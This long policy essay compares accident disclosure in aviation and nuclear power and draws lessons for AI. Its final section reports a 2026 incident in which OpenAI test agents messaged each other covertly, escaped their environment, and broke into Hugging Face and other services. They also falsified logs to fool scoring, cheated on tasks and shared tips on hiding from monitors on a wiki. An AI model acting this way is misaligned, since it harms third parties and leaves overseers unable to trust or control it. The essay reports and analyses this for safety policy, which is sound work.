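Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In May 1975 the FAA set up its own reporting programme and promised not to discipline most people who used it. Many in the industry distrusted the promise, because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots, to run the programme. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA said its role as an enforcer would discourage trust in the system.

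The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else involved in a flight can send a report. Two analysts read it within five working days and may telephone the reporter for details. They remove the names of people and companies, return the part of the form that identifies the reporter as proof of submission, and eventually destroy the original. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity. The analysts send warnings about hazards to whoever can fix them, and put the most useful reports in a public database. Because the company names are gone, an airline can learn from a competitor's mistake but can't easily use it to take the competitor's passengers.

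The system offers two kinds of protection, as the programme's then director explains in Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA will not use a report as evidence against anyone. It will also waive the fine or licence suspension for a violation it discovers in some other way, provided that:

- the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
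- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

The FAA can still record the violation. It narrowed the waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether to keep it, and Reynard thinks the earlier, more generous version would eventually have ended the programme. He also thinks a reporting system could work without the waiver, but not without the promise never to use reports as evidence.

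Confidentiality and immunity do not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, with the names attached. This probably makes the scheme easier for the public to accept, since nobody can escape responsibility for a fatal crash by reporting it.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and sent out 130 alerts, according to Billings, a NASA researcher. The FAA and others answered 108 of these alerts and were taking action on 70. The system received 106,087 reports in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports in total and sent out more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to correct a hazard, so the system still depends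 on the FAA, airports and airlines to respond.

These numbers show that people trust the system enough to use it, but they don't measure how safe flying is. More reports could mean more hazards or more willingness to report them, and *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online encyclopedia article, warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the counts alone. The risk of dying on a US airline flight is now below 1 in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025), but reporting isn't the only reason. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airlines to install an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* calls this the most significant result of the accident and says the alarm and its successor helped reduce such crashes from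 one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million.

Airlines had also begun to share incident information with each other without going through a government agency. The UK Flight Safety Committee started in 1959 with nine members and grew to about a hundred, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*. Members may use what they hear at its meetings but may not reveal who said it. An airline loses little by telling a rival about a confusing chart, because the information does not help the rival sell tickets. A manufacturer has more to lose by disclosing a fault in a product it is trying to sell.

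### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines used much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace its 737. In July 2011, with American Airlines about to order hundreds of Airbus jets, Boeing offered a 737 with new engines instead. That was faster and cheaper, and existing 737 pilots might need little extra training.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Although the aircraft had two sensors, MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who set the training requirements did not know that Boeing had made the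 software more powerful. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed time in a simulator.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew regain control and they landed safely, but their notes for the mechanics left out the stall warning and the step that had saved them. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. As with the United crew in 1974, one crew had survived the problem shortly before it killed others, and the details did not reach the people who needed them.

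Boeing told airlines about MCAS less than two weeks after the crash. That November, an American captain complained to ASRS that the aircraft's manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

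Pilots can't report a danger they don't know exists, so ASRS could not have made up for Boeing's silence before the first crash. After that crash, the FAA had enough information to ground the aircraft and chose not to. Competition with Airbus helps explain why Boeing wanted to avoid extra training, but the FAA's reliance on Boeing's own staff to check much of the design also contributed to the crashes.

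### Korean Air Lines flight 007

Governments can have even stronger reasons for secrecy than manufacturers. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul, killing 269 people. At first the Soviet government did not admit shooting down the airliner, and then it said the plane had been on a spying mission. ICAO investigated that year without the flight recorders and could only suggest likely reasons for the navigation error.

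Soviet divers had recovered the recorders within about two months. Soviet ships kept pretending to search so that American and Japanese crews would not suspect this. In a secret memo, the defence minister and the head of the KGB advised against handing the recorders over, because Western governments could use the data to support their own version of events. Russian President Boris Yeltsin published the documents in October 1992, about nine years after the divers' discovery, and ICAO received the tapes the following January. Its second inquiry found that the crew had probably left the autopilot holding a fixed compass heading without noticing.

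The Soviet Union had belonged to ICAO since 1970, so membership alone did not produce disclosure. A government that has deliberately fired on an airliner also has little to gain from an inquiry that avoids blame. The tapes came out after the Soviet state had collapsed, not because ICAO had found a way to enforce its rules. ICAO's members agreed on one response much sooner, amending the Chicago Convention in 1984 to say that states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

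An accident in a secret military AI project would probably resemble flight 007 more than TWA 514, because the government would control the evidence and might fear that disclosing it would reveal its capabilities to a rival. Commercial AI developers fall between airlines and governments in their incentive to withhold evidence, because a detailed account of an accident could reveal how their models work.

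### Why aviation avoided a race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, competitors keep lowering their safety standards to avoid falling behind. Hunt (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, studied why this had not happened in aviation and what AI developers could learn from that. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), the study describes a measured approach that starts with less critical uses. Hunt also identifies two important ways AI differs from aviation: developers release new versions much faster, and machine-learning models are harder to inspect than traditional software.

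Hunt's case is encouraging about what companies can do under a strong regulator, but less so about companies without one, because aircraft manufacturers need approval before their planes can carry passengers. The 737 MAX also shows that competition can weaken safety even in this industry, although in that case it compromised one aircraft design rather than standards everywhere.

Airlines share an interest in safety because a crash at one can frighten passengers away from all of them. Nuclear operators have a similar interest, which is one reason they inspect each other's plants. But lost sales may be a weak deterrent. The economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that a fatal crash reduced the value of an American airline's shares by only about 1% on average, far less than the crash cost society. AI companies may also share the blame for a disaster at one of them, but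 that might not outweigh what each could gain by getting ahead.

The power to ground aircraft is a stronger incentive. When regulators ground a model, every airline has to stop flying it, so none loses passengers to a competitor flying the same model. The manufacturer can still lose orders to its rivals. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, and most other countries followed before the FAA did on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved new training. BOAC's first grounding of the Comet had no such condition for ending it. Foreign regulators had less reason than the FAA to protect Boeing. A pause in AI development might likewise be more credible if countries other than the developer's own could trigger it.

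ASRS shows the value of sending reports to a body that has no power to punish. But its protection mainly covers individuals who make honest mistakes, and it gives a company no reason to reveal a flaw in its own product. Penalties for concealment may work better for companies. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. This leaves open how far reporting duties for AI should combine protection for employees with penalties for companies. Removing company names from reports would protect AI developers less than airlines, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was involved.

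Airlines have shared their failures for decades, which disproves the claim that fierce competitors never do. We can't tell from history how often competitors conceal failures, because successful concealment leaves no public record. We know about flight 007's recorders because the Soviet government fell, and about MCAS because two aircraft crashed. We also can't use these cases to separate the effect of reporting from the effects of better alarms, training and design, which arrived at the same time.

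The aviation industry learned much of what it knows about safety by investigating crashes, because each crash left the rest of the industry intact and able to correct the fault. If the worst AI accident could be catastrophic, developers would have to learn mainly from near misses, most of which would happen on a company's own computers, where no outsider would see them.

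## Accident reporting in nuclear power

Civil nuclear power grew out of weapons programmes and inherited their secrecy, which makes it a closer comparison with frontier AI than aviation is. Companies that run nuclear plants now inspect each other's work, and governments have promised to warn their neighbours of serious accidents. Most of these arrangements followed accidents that someone could have prevented by acting on an earlier warning.

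The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the American nuclear programme from the Army to a civilian commission. The original bill would have allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries, but Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* explains that the version Truman signed restricted civilian as well as military data. A 1954 law let private American companies build reactors, and a year later scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed reactor research at a United Nations conference in Geneva. In Britain and the Soviet Union, the state bodies that made plutonium for bombs also developed reactors for power stations. By then scientists could discuss reactor physics fairly freely, but governments still treated accidents as secrets.

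### Two accidents in the autumn of 1957

On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet weapons plant near Kyshtym in the southern Urals. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) reports that the explosion contaminated 20,000 square kilometres, where 270,000 people lived. The Soviet government evacuated about 10,000 people and kept the accident secret. It first admitted the explosion in June 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

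The CIA had known for decades but kept quiet. By 1960, informants and aerial photographs had given it a clear picture of what had happened. Rabl attributes its silence to fear of damaging the new nuclear industry's image and raising questions about Hanford, the American government's own plutonium plant. The CIA probably also wanted to protect its sources.

Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the accident in a British magazine in 1976. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported that the following year the Critical Mass Energy Project, an American citizens' group, obtained CIA files under the Freedom of Information Act and accused the agency of hiding for nearly 20 years what it knew. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory still thought Medvedev's account less likely than a series of minor incidents exaggerated by rumour. Soviet records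 later showed that Medvedev was much closer to the truth, according to *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019). A panel of advisers suggested the CIA publish an unclassified account to correct the exaggerated stories, but an official recommended against it.

Even Soviet engineers may not have known about the accident. In the late 1970s, American visitors asked about it the officials in charge of civil power stations, who said they knew nothing of such incidents and dealt only with peaceful plants, according to papers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

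On 10 October 1957, eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, fuel caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. The fire burned for 16 hours. A committee under the physicist William Penney interviewed 37 people between 17 and 25 October, according to the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had just restored Britain's close relationship with the United States after the Suez crisis when he received a report which, according to Sun, revealed that the production of material for a megaton bomb had contributed to the fire.

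Macmillan told his Cabinet that publishing the report would not be in the public interest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, he ordered a rewrite, and officials tried to recover every copy of the original. On 8 November he told Parliament he wanted to give the fullest possible information, and he presented what Hansard (1957) records as a "less technical version". Alfred Robens, an opposition MP, then stressed how important exports of nuclear power stations were to Britain. Macmillan assured him that this kind of accident could not happen in the civil stations. The public learned the committee's full findings when the government released the papers thirty years later.

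A spokesman for Britain's Atomic Energy Authority said after the release that the main concern had been how full disclosure would affect American perceptions. But the Los Angeles Times also reports that members of an American atomic energy team received information from the original inquiry, so Macmillan cannot have been trying to keep all the facts from American experts. He was more likely worried about Congress, which had to change the 1946 law before the two countries could fully share nuclear weapons research again. Congress changed it in 1958.

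Britain's secrecy did less harm than the Soviet Union's, because Parliament and the public knew within weeks that there had been a serious fire and roughly what had caused it. In both countries, though, a government that wanted bombs quickly also decided what people could know about the dangers of making them. The CIA's silence suggests that a rival that discovers an accident won't necessarily disclose it, since the rival may have similar plants to protect.

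### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

Twenty years later, an American company failed to pass on a warning about civilian reactors. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio. Cooling water escaped, the pressure fell and the remaining water began to boil. Steam pushed water up into the tank where the operators measured the water level, so they thought the reactor had too much water and cut off the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they discovered the open valve and closed another one behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel was not damaged.

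Joe Kelly, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, suggested in a memo on 1 November that the company warn its other customers. Devanney's *A Little Background* recounts that the operator training department dismissed the idea, and that one of its staff replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency cooling, sent a much stronger memo warning that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. A year later the company still had not warned its customers.

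On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The reactor was running at 97% power, and the operators made the same mistake. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

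The owners of the two plants sold electricity in different regions, so competition between power companies doesn't explain why the warning failed to get through. Devanney describes a turf war between departments at Babcock & Wilcox rather than a decision to conceal anything, though the company might have hesitated to advertise a weakness in its reactors because its customers could buy from Westinghouse next time. The NRC also knew about the incident at Davis-Besse but issued no warning that would have prepared the operators in Pennsylvania. As with United's near miss in 1974, the people who received the warning did not think it important enough to pass on.

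### Why American utilities policed each other

Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It analyses incidents and sends warnings to every plant. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years. The team grades the plant, and INPO shares the grade with the utility but not the public.

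Joseph Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, explains why the companies agreed to this. They believed the industry might not survive another serious accident, whichever company caused it, so each had a stake in how the worst operator ran its reactors. INPO used this shared risk to put pressure on chief executives. At an annual meeting, its president showed them every utility's score. An executive whose plants did badly had to sit among colleagues who knew that his mistakes might harm their companies too.

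The companies also had financial reasons to care. U.S. nuclear liability law requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the responsible plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor in 1975 and is now more than $150 million. The utilities' mutual insurer, founded after Three Mile Island, requires its members to belong to INPO and charges higher premiums to those with bad INPO grades.

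The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much pressure INPO could exert and how long it took. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered it to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that its management was at fault, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Rees considers the government's power to close plants an important part of INPO's influence, because a utility that ignored its peers knew the NRC might act next.

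INPO inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the high-pressure water. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let it delay an inspection by several weeks, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million after admitting that its employees had misled the agency.

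Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold INPO reports requested by the Critical Mass Energy Project, largely because companies might otherwise stop providing such information voluntarily. NASA's reporting system for pilots is more open and carries less risk for those who report, because it publishes reports without names. But removing names from a report of a reactor meltdown would not hide which plant it described.

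Unlike AI companies, most utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a utility lost nothing by helping another run its plant better. This changed in the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors or moved them into companies that had to compete. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no sign that these reactors became less safe, and some measures improved. This is encouraging evidence that peer review can survive competition. But a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so avoiding faults also made these companies more profitable. AI developers may not profit as directly from caution.

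### What Soviet engineers knew before Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design descended from reactors that made plutonium. Under some conditions, including those on the night of the accident, extra steam in the core sped up the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. Lowering the control rods to stop the reaction could also speed it up. Each rod had a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, hanging below its neutron-absorbing part. When the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. Lowering the rod first replaced this water with graphite, which sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

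*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had already shown Soviet engineers serious weaknesses in the reactor design. The staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused that accident, because the organisations that ran the plants did not exchange such information. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that built nuclear weapons and Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry, which probably made matters worse.

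After the Leningrad accident, the authorities added a rule that operators must shut down the reactor if fewer than the equivalent of 15 control rods remained in the core. Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They did not know that breaking it could make the emergency shutdown itself dangerous. The reactor's computer was about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the equivalent number of rods in the core, so during the critical part of the test the operators probably did not know how far below the minimum they were.

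Engineers measured the effect of the graphite in late 1983 while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and also found it at Chernobyl's unit 4, which later exploded. The chief designer told the other plants about the problem, promised changes to the rods and proposed a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw. The designer never made the changes, and no plant adopted the limit. The IAEA's advisers wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten", partly because many engineers thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. A Soviet commission later calculated that even the proposed limit would have allowed far too few rods in the core.

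The organisations running the plants were warned about the rods, but Chernobyl's staff never learned the causes of the Leningrad accident. The warning came without an instruction, and the Soviet regulator was too weak to insist on one.

During a safety test on 26 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl raised almost all the control rods out of the reactor core. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the returning rods were probably the final trigger for a power surge that destroyed the reactor. The Soviet government said nothing to other countries until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radioactive particles on their shoes.

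In Vienna that August, Soviet scientists presented a long account of the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, Western analysts thought it conceded a good deal, including the danger from steam. But the scientists blamed the operators for most of what happened and did not mention the flaw in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and largely repeated it.

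Some Western analysts found that steam alone could not easily account for the power surge in the Soviet data, and suggested that the control rods had contributed. Soviet experts admitted this effect in 1987. In its 1992 report, the IAEA group withdrew several accusations against the operators and put more weight on the reactor's design, though it still thought the operators had acted very unwisely. The Soviet presentation was incomplete, but it included enough data for outsiders to notice that something was missing. If an AI company published only its own conclusions about an accident, outsiders would not have the data to notice such a gap.

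### The agreements that followed Chernobyl

Before Chernobyl, countries had few binding international obligations on nuclear safety. Power stations, unlike aeroplanes and ships, do not cross borders, so governments regarded them as a domestic matter. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) describes how radioactive fallout changed that view. Within four months of the accident, governments negotiated one treaty on warning each other about accidents and another on providing help.

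The first of these, the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. The government concerned must immediately tell the countries at risk and the IAEA what happened, when and where. It must then provide details such as the likely cause, the amount released and the weather forecast. It may mark this information as confidential, so it can warn its neighbours without telling everyone. The convention has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

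The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes reactors in submarines, but its list of facilities does not include nuclear weapons. Governments "may notify" others of accidents outside the list, but they don't have to. The five countries that officially had nuclear weapons declared that they would report such accidents voluntarily. China (1986), for example, confirmed in a note to the IAEA that it would report those that might have radiological effects across borders. Enforcement is also weak, because the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all refused to be bound by the procedures for taking disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

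The convention also does not require anyone to report near misses, so even if it had been in force earlier, it would not have covered the stuck valve at Davis-Besse or the measurements at Ignalina. Operators share that kind of information through a separate body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in Moscow in May 1989. WANO extended INPO's peer review methods to the rest of the world, and every company that runs a commercial nuclear power station belongs to it. Soviet and Western engineers were soon inspecting each other's plants, although their governments still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

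WANO did not prevent its members from hiding problems. In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) admitted that it had falsified safety records for years. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami almost 16 metres high could hit its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The company gave the regulator this figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. WANO has since required an inspection of every plant at least once every four years.

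In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which helps governments explain to the public how serious an accident is. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below it. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7, Kyshtym 6, and Windscale and Three Mile Island 5. The country where the accident happens chooses the rating. Japan first rated Fukushima 4 and took a month to raise it to 7, partly because it needed time to estimate how much radioactive material had escaped.

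The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) created binding duties to prevent accidents in civil nuclear power stations on land. Each member country must have a regulator separate from the bodies promoting nuclear power, and must report on its plants every three years for other members to review. In the preamble, the parties reaffirm that the country where a plant is located is responsible for its safety. The convention sets no penalties for a poor report, so it depends on governments' wish to avoid embarrassment.

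### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a missile testing site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Rosatom said the accident involved "isotopic power sources". *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that American analysts concluded from satellite images and the movements of a nuclear cargo ship that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. A Kremlin spokesman later seemed to confirm this.

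Russia has seven monitoring stations that detect radioactive particles for the Vienna organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban treaty. The two nearest the explosion of 8 August 2019, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August. The Fiji Times reports that a simulation showed the radioactive plume reaching the first of them that day. By 13 August only two of the seven were still transmitting. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) notes that the Russian Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test.

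Russian officials first blamed communications problems for the missing data, then said that sending it was voluntary. They had a legal argument, because the test-ban treaty has never come into force. Nobody outside Russia proved that the stations were shut down deliberately, but experts interviewed in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) were convinced that they were. The stations that stopped transmitting included those most likely to detect the plume, and its particles could have helped foreign experts work out how the missile was powered.

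When the IAEA asked about the explosion, Russia replied that the notification convention did not apply because the facility was not for peaceful use. This interpretation was questionable because the convention covers reactors wherever they are, peaceful or not, so Russia's argument fails if the missile contained a reactor. A better argument would have been that the release was too small to affect anyone abroad. One scientist told Bushuev and Lasica that if the reported peak of 2 microsieverts per hour was correct, people nearby received less radiation than passengers on a transatlantic flight.

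Russia kept the technical details secret but could not hide the accident. The stations had stopped sending data, which drew attention to it, and the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis commented that "making guilty parties act guilty" is an underrated part of verification. The American government also responded differently than it had to Kyshtym. In October 2019 an American official told the United Nations that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion while Russia was recovering a missile from the sea. This time the United States wanted to win a dispute over new weapons, and it had no similar missile of its own to protect.

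### Arms, markets and domestic politics

People rarely write down why they are hiding an accident, so separating their motives is partly guesswork. The table shows the most likely motives in each case.

| Who held back information | Arms rivalry | Commercial interests | Domestic politics or bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet government, Kyshtym | Strong: a weapons plant | None | Strong: the state could conceal almost anything |
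| CIA, Kyshtym | Some: protecting sources | Some: the industry's image | Strong: questions about Hanford |
| Macmillan, Windscale | Strong: American help with weapons | Some: reactor exports | Some: public confidence |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Davis-Besse | None | Possible: its reputation | Strong: a dispute between departments |
| Soviet authorities, reactor flaws | Indirect: the design came from weapons work | None | Strong: designers defended their work |
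| Russian government, Nyonoksa | Strong: a secret missile | None | Some: the deaths and local alarm |

Competition for customers was rarely the main reason the nuclear industry stayed silent about safety problems, but the industry also had unusually little competition. Aviation is therefore a better guide to how companies behave when disclosure could cost them sales. The nuclear record is more informative about what might happen if governments took over frontier AI development. Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams because the race in their model was safer with fewer competitors. Yet the Soviet Union's state nuclear industry had no commercial competitors, and its engineers still failed to act on what they knew about the RBMK. A merged AI project would need an independent regulator, and outsiders would need access to its data.

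Concealment was worst when the same authority built the weapon, investigated the accident and controlled the evidence. This arrangement gradually ended for civil reactors but mostly continued for military ones. Any agreement on AI incidents, including one between the United States and China, would face the same problem if it exempted military systems, because both countries' armed forces want to use many of the models that companies sell.

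### Rules made before a disaster

Some rules on reporting and assistance existed before the accidents they are usually associated with. American plants already had to report unusual events to the NRC before 1979, which is how the NRC knew about the incident at Davis-Besse. In 1963, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed an agreement with the IAEA to help each other after radiation accidents. The IAEA also drafted a wider agreement, but abandoned it in the 1960s when it proved impossible to reach.

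Three Mile Island revived the idea of a treaty. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA to prepare one, but governments expected negotiations to take a long time and settled for voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1984 and 1985. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA also trace a programme of safety inspections in 1982 and an incident-reporting system in 1983 to the American accident. Diplomats therefore had much of the groundwork ready when Chernobyl made a treaty urgent, which may be why they needed only four months to produce one.

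Governments decided who would pay for a nuclear accident long before they decided who must report one. The US Congress limited the liability of nuclear companies on 2 September 1957, less than four weeks before the Kyshtym accident, and European governments agreed on a liability treaty in 1960. They acted without needing a disaster to persuade them, because companies refused to build reactors without knowing how much they might have to pay. Governments could have required companies to share accident reports in return for that protection, but did not. AI developers also want things from governments, such as electricity, land for data centres and protection from lawsuits, so governments could ask for incident reports in return before a disaster happens.

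## Disclosure of AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Nobody was hurt, and the models took only a limited amount of private data. OpenAI has since published more about the episode than the law required. But Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and outsiders later found other incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed.

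### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when agents that should have been working separately began leaving each other messages on an internal server. Two weeks later, one of them reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw both behaviours in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the server down, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the messages, so OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing. Before the Three Mile Island accident, someone at Babcock & Wilcox had similarly seen a problem that the people who needed to know never heard about.

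The tests measured how well models could hack. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may have had no solution. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and resumed contact with each other. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Most already had the answers they needed and had misunderstood the scoring, so the break-in did not improve their results.

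Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been hacked. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems. The two companies compared the stolen login details they had found and realised on 20 July that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed this publicly the next day.

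*Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents had accessed four more services. OpenAI staff first said at a security conference in August that the trouble went back to May (Fortune, 2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages and reach the internet during training | May | 6 August | OpenAI |
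| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Agents access four other services | July | 30 July | OpenAI |
| Agents take over part of OpenAI's research systems | 13–19 July | 6 August | OpenAI |
| Agents use a German wiki as a message board | About two months, including June | 4 September | Reuters |
| Six lesser incidents | From October 2025 | 16 September | OpenAI |
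| Agents use US government websites in unexpected ways | Not stated | 25 September | OpenAI and the research lab Transluce |

### What METR could examine

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and received more than a thousand full transcripts. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

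In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. They did this to fool the automated scoring, not people, but future investigators may not be able to trust such records the way crash investigators trust a flight recorder.

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, mostly the final week. It left out the incidents during training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

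*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several critics of these terms. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the exercise to a crash investigation after someone had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, who studies AI safety at the University of Montreal, said groups like METR have to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it can withdraw their access at any time. Wijk and colleagues themselves call the exercise an excellent precedent. It was better than no outside review, and it produced findings embarrassing to OpenAI. But under the aviation rules, an airline does not decide which days investigators may study. The scope of this review excluded why nobody acted on what the internal team saw in May, which was the most important question for preventing a repeat.

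### The wiki and the wider search

OpenAI said nothing all summer about the more than 15,000 edits its agents had made to a German wiki, where they shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. According to Nolan, employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed employees to do so. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and it had refused to answer.

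In its defence, OpenAI said that it considered the wiki incident an example of misalignment, meaning a model fails to do what people intend, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. It had handled the Hugging Face break-in as an ordinary security breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction, since only the break-in had security consequences for another company. But the wiki also belonged to someone else, and its moderators had to delete the agents' pages.

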